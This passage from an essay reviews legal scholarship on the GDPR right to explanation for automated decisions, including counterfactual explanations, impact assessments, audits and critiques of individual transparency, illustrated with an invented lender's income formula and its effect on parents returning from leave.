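Their method also ignores causal links between the items in a record. Suppose the applicant in the euro example follows the advice to earn 100 euros more, but needs a car for the new job and pays 60 euros a month for it. The result of the lender's formula then falls from 900 to 880, and the lender refuses again. Wachter and colleagues accept that such links can make a counterfactual unreliable as advice, though the search can vary several items together, and a lender could contractually promise the loan to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set time. The links matter less for contesting a decision, they argue, because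 a typing error in the income field does not alter the debt field, so someone checking a file for mistakes can reasonably treat the items as independent.

### Whether the advice gives the decision-maker more power

Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), objects to governments' use of even correct counterfactuals. Pamuk argues that a correct counterfactual gives people more power to get what they want, but tells them so little about the reasons for a decision that they can only choose whether to follow it. When the outcome matters enough, they have to follow it, and the state gains power over how they live.

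Officials' power comes partly from choosing which counterfactuals to give. Pamuk notes that existing methods usually produce only a few, and that some of the best produce just one. If officials pick the one they think best for the person, they are being paternalistic. If they pick the smallest change or choose at random, they may ignore the person's interests. In either case, the person cannot tell how the officials chose.

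Pamuk imagines a child protection system that gives parents advice on how to keep their child. Parents might be advised to be punctual for appointments, give up alcohol or move house. Existing systems score the risk to children, but the counterfactual advice is hypothetical. Social workers make similar demands, but Pamuk answers that parents can argue with a social worker, and that a social worker's demands are more likely to make sense to them. People who comply with an algorithm's advice also make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

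This argument is strong against using counterfactuals as instructions, but weaker against using them to contest a decision. A parent who learns that a missed appointment made the decisive difference to the score, and proves that the appointment never existed, has not submitted to anything. But Pamuk also argues that counterfactuals put the responsibility on the individual, because they present the refusal as the result of something about that person. The applicant who needed £45,000, for example, learns the threshold but not why the lender set it there.

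Letting people choose their own questions would remove some of this power. In 2014, Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale proposed letting consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effects, and Wachter and colleagues consider their own method compatible with this proposal. CK could then have asked how a different address would have changed her score, even if Dun & Bradstreet didn't think it worth mentioning. Someone would have to pay for such a service, and enough queries might reveal much of the formula. CK would also learn only that her address counted, and would still need a way to challenge its use.

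## Linking individual explanations to oversight of the whole system

Anyone who compared the explanations for all five law students would have seen that race changed only in the black students' explanations. A rejected applicant usually sees only one file, so they can't make that comparison. *Binary Governance* (Kaminski, 2019) argues that the law needs both individual rights and direct regulation of decision-making systems, because neither can replace the other.

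### Three reasons for regulating algorithms

Kaminski thinks governing algorithms is hard largely because people want it for different reasons. The most common reason, which she calls instrumental, is to prevent bad results such as errors and discrimination. That goal favours tools that work on a whole system, such as technical requirements before launch, audits and oversight boards.

Kaminski's dignitary reason in *Binary Governance* concerns respect for the person. Many European critics believe that letting a machine decide about people treats them as objects. Kaminski also argues that a system that judges people by their correlations with others can fail to treat them as individuals, a concern she thinks appeals across cultures. Profiling can also narrow the choices people see, and a company can manipulate people who don't know how or why it is targeting them.

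The justificatory reason is that a decision-making system should be legitimate, much as the rule of law requires officials to be. Kaminski notes that a human can consider a fact outside the usual rules when ignoring it would be unfair, for instance that a speeding driver was on the way to hospital.

Even if an audit nearly eliminated wrongly issued speeding fines, that driver would still have nobody to tell about the hospital. A hearing would help the driver, but not people who never complain when a faulty camera misreads them. Kaminski therefore combines individual due process rights with collaborative governance, in which public authorities and the regulated companies share the work of setting and checking rules. The GDPR already contains both, and its collaborative side includes impact assessments, codes of conduct and certification schemes.

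### What individual rights add to collaborative governance

Regulators have good reason to involve companies, which know their own systems better than regulators do. But a regulator that works closely with companies may come to share their views. Kaminski argues that collaborative governance fails without some accountability to the public and to the people affected, and she finds little of it in the GDPR. An impact assessment should be a conversation between the company, the regulator and the people affected or their organisations, but under the GDPR companies mostly use it internally or discuss it with the regulator.

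That leaves individual explanations as one of the few ways for outsiders to learn anything about the system. Kaminski concludes that they must both give people the respect and reasons she thinks everyone deserves and inform the public about the system. To inform the public, campaign groups and journalists would have to gather many people's explanations and work out how the system treats a group, perhaps with the help of freedom of information requests. They could then put pressure on the company through bad publicity or lost customers. Kaminski suspects that the public may find individual stories of bias more palatable than an agency's statistics.

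She expects this to be slow and expensive, and asks whether explanations under the GDPR will be good enough for it. CK's case gives some reason for doubt, since she spent more than five years after a final ruling trying to get one explanation. A campaign group that needed 500 of them could not work at that speed, although the 2025 judgment should make later requests easier.

Kaminski also expects individual rights and collaborative governance to conflict at times. One likely conflict is over impact assessments. More openness could make them less candid, because a company that expects a rejected applicant's lawyer to read its assessment has a reason to leave out faults it might admit privately to a regulator.

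### One law for two audiences

Kaminski (2019) argues in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* that the dispute over a single right has obscured how much else the GDPR requires of automated decision-making. She reads the regulation's articles together with its recitals and the official guidelines, much as the Court of Justice drew on Recital 71 in 2025.

Reading the law as a whole also helps determine how much detail a company must disclose. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of transparency in the regulation. Individual rights aim at "legibility", meaning that the person using them can understand the system. The tools for overseeing whole systems bring in experts, who can use far more technical material. On this view, CK doesn't need the scoring formula as long as someone with the right skills and powers can examine it.

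### From an impact assessment to an explanation

Kaminski and Malgieri wanted to know how these two kinds of transparency could support each other. They propose using the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which Article 35 of the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. That includes extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The assessment must contain at least:

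1. a description of the processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
4. the measures planned to deal with those risks.

If a high risk would remain despite the measures, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts. When the risk changes, it must review the assessment where necessary.

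A company that has done an algorithmic impact assessment properly has already written down much of what an explanation needs. Kaminski and Malgieri want companies to use the assessment deliberately to produce what they call "multi-layered explanations". The conference version of their proposal, *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, describes layers covering general information about the algorithm, groups, and the legal justification for individual decisions. It treats explanation as a circular process instead of a single statement.

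The invented lender from the earlier sections requires monthly income minus twice the debt payments to be at least 1,000 euros. Suppose, for example, it averages income over the past twelve months. Before launch, its staff test the formula on old applications. It refuses 20% of most applicants but 45% of those who returned from parental leave within the past year, because the months on leave lower their average. The lender records this as a risk. As a safeguard, it adds a box to the application form for applicants who have been on leave, and an employee reviews any refusal where the box is ticked.

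| Layer | What the invented lender tells people |
|---|---|
| The system | It uses income and debt payments, averages income over twelve months and tests the formula on past applications. |
| Effects on groups | The formula refuses people back from parental leave more than twice as often as others, so an employee reviews their refusals. |
| A single decision | This applicant's average income was 1,800 euros and needed to be 2,000. The lender uses a yearly average because it considers a single month's pay a poor guide to whether someone can repay. |

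The applicant in the last row earns 2,400 euros a month, but spent six of the past twelve months on leave at 1,200 a month. She pays 500 a month on debts, which leaves 800 under the formula. With only a counterfactual, she would learn that she needed to raise her average income by 200 euros. From the group layer, she learns that the lender knows about the problem and that an employee should have looked at her file. She had overlooked the box. She contests the refusal and points out that her current pay would give a result of 1,400.

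If thirty people complain about the same thing, the lender learns that its safeguard doesn't work. It reopens the assessment and switches to a three-month average. This helps parents but hurts hotel workers who apply after the low season, so the staff have to test the new formula, look for another safeguard and rewrite all three layers.

The legal justification in the last layer lets the applicant challenge the lender's reason for using a yearly average, which she could not do if she were given only the income threshold.

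Kaminski and Malgieri also argue that the assessment can count as one of the "suitable safeguards" that Article 22 requires. The wording allows this reading, since the article lists what a controller must do "at least". If a court agreed, an applicant might be able to challenge a decision because the lender skipped the assessment or did it badly, even if every figure in the file was correct. That would give one person considerable influence over the whole system, but the argument is still a scholarly proposal.

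### Who gets to read the assessment

The GDPR does not require the lender to tell anyone about the 45%. Kaminski and Malgieri accept that it requires neither public input into the impact assessment nor its publication, although the official guidelines recommend both as good practice. They call the assessment "a form of monitored self-regulation" and suggest drawing up a model algorithmic impact assessment for companies to follow.

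In a later article, *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) write that the GDPR does require companies to consult affected groups during the assessment. The apparent contradiction comes from Article 35, which requires a company to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate" and lets it take its commercial interests into account. A lender that doesn't want to consult parents can probably find a reason to consider consultation inappropriate.

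Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. It must be carried out by public bodies, private companies that provide public services or use high-risk AI for credit scoring, and some insurers. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, finds that this too is largely a self-assessment, with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the result to an authority. The duty does not apply yet because legislators postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 27 until December 2027.

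The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to enter summaries of both kinds of assessment in an EU database that is mostly open to the public. Private lenders have no equivalent duty, so the hypothetical lender could send its results to the authority without telling its applicants anything about the group layer.

Even publication would help only people who could use it. *Voices In, Voices Out*, by Kaminski, reviews several laws and other instruments that give affected groups a role, and finds that none adequately plans for the transparency and expertise those groups would need. Her 2025 article with Malgieri proposes treating these groups as rights holders who could contest an AI system together. A successful challenge could change the system's design or whether it stays in use. In the lender's case, the thirty parents could challenge the yearly average in one proceeding, and the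 lender could not end the matter by approving their loans one by one. The proposal goes well beyond Article 22, which addresses decisions about one person at a time.

### Audits and the threat of fines

*The Next Chapter in the GDPR's "Right to Explanation" Debate* (Casey, 2018) argues that the GDPR as written has more force than scholars had recognised, because they had focused on one chapter and overlooked the new enforcement powers in others. Data protection authorities can investigate companies and fine them up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations. Since these authorities enforce the right to explanation, in practice they also decide much of what it means.

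Casey accepts that the right may not guarantee people a complete explanation of decisions made about them. Casey argues that its "true power" comes from combining it with audits of algorithms and with data protection by design, the duty to build the regulation's principles into a system from the start. A lender that expects an audit will want to know before launch how its formula affects parents, even if no parent ever asks for an explanation. Casey predicted that such practices would become standard among companies using machine learning, inside and outside the EU. *Rethinking Explainable Machines* (2019), written with Ashkon Farhangi and Roland Vogl, develops the argument.

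In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, Loredan (2026) also proposes implementing the right to explanation through data protection by design.

This is close to Kaminski and Malgieri's proposal, but it relies less on applicants and more on companies' fear of regulators. CK's experience counts somewhat against it, since the City of Vienna refused to enforce the order to explain her score. One unenforced order doesn't refute an argument about how companies design their systems, but few companies will change their designs if authorities rarely enforce such orders.

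### The "transparency fallacy"

In *Slave to the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2017) doubt that anyone should begin with individual explanations. They warn that the search for a right to explanation may be a distraction or, worse, may encourage a "transparency fallacy", in which people get an illusion of remedy instead of substantive help. Privacy law has long given people rights that they must exercise themselves. This has put an unreasonable burden on the average person, who lacks the time and knowledge to question every company that holds their data.

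Edwards and Veale also objected that the GDPR was unclear about when a right to explanation would apply, and that the explanations computer scientists can produce may not match what the law means by "meaningful information". The Court of Justice has since answered much of the first objection. Whether the second holds depends on the system and on who is asking for the explanation. Edwards and Veale did see promise in explanations that let people explore how a model treats cases similar to their own, particularly if engineers could derive these explanations from outside the model without exposing trade secrets.

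But they put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, including the rights to erase data and to move it to another company, data protection by design, impact assessments and certification. *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR*, from the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, describes one of their proposals as partly removing transparency as a necessary step towards accountability. That challenges the idea that explanation has to come first.

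Kaminski reviewed their article in 2018 for Jotwell, an online journal where law professors discuss each other's work. She accepts much of it and recommends it for showing how many tools the GDPR contains besides the right to explanation. She too wonders whether people will use their individual rights. *Binary Governance* relies on the collaborative tools that Edwards and Veale prefer.

Kaminski mainly objects that they dismiss individual transparency almost in passing. The tools they prefer depend on companies assessing and certifying themselves, and the assessments are not public. Without some outside scrutiny, companies could capture the system, or regulators could miss what campaign groups and independent experts know. She adds that an explanation has value for the person who receives it, as a matter of dignity and legitimacy, even if it never improves the system.

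The reply is a good argument against relying on impact assessments alone, but it is less convincing about the burden on individuals. Edwards and Veale themselves point out that the GDPR has no true class action and that data protection authorities often lack money and staff. Kaminski suggests letting campaign groups and journalists combine explanations, but they have little money either, and someone must still make each request.

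Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, define accountability as a relationship in which an institution must justify its conduct to someone who can impose a sanction if the justification is inadequate. They think a technical explanation of what the rules are matters only if it helps to establish why the rules are that way. They also doubt that people can understand a whole system from information about single decisions. They want companies to justify their design choices, including their commercial aims, to regulators with enough information, money and power to judge those choices, much as Pamuk wants governments to justify whole systems.

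Kaminski and Malgieri's third layer partly answers this objection because it includes a justification as well as a description. But the loan applicant cannot punish a bad justification herself. She would have to take it to a court or a regulator, and the regulator could have asked for it without her.

In the invented case, the lender's staff found the problem with parental leave before anyone applied, as Edwards and Veale would hope. But the staff did not foresee that applicants would overlook the box, and they learned this only because rejected parents understood their refusals well enough to complain.
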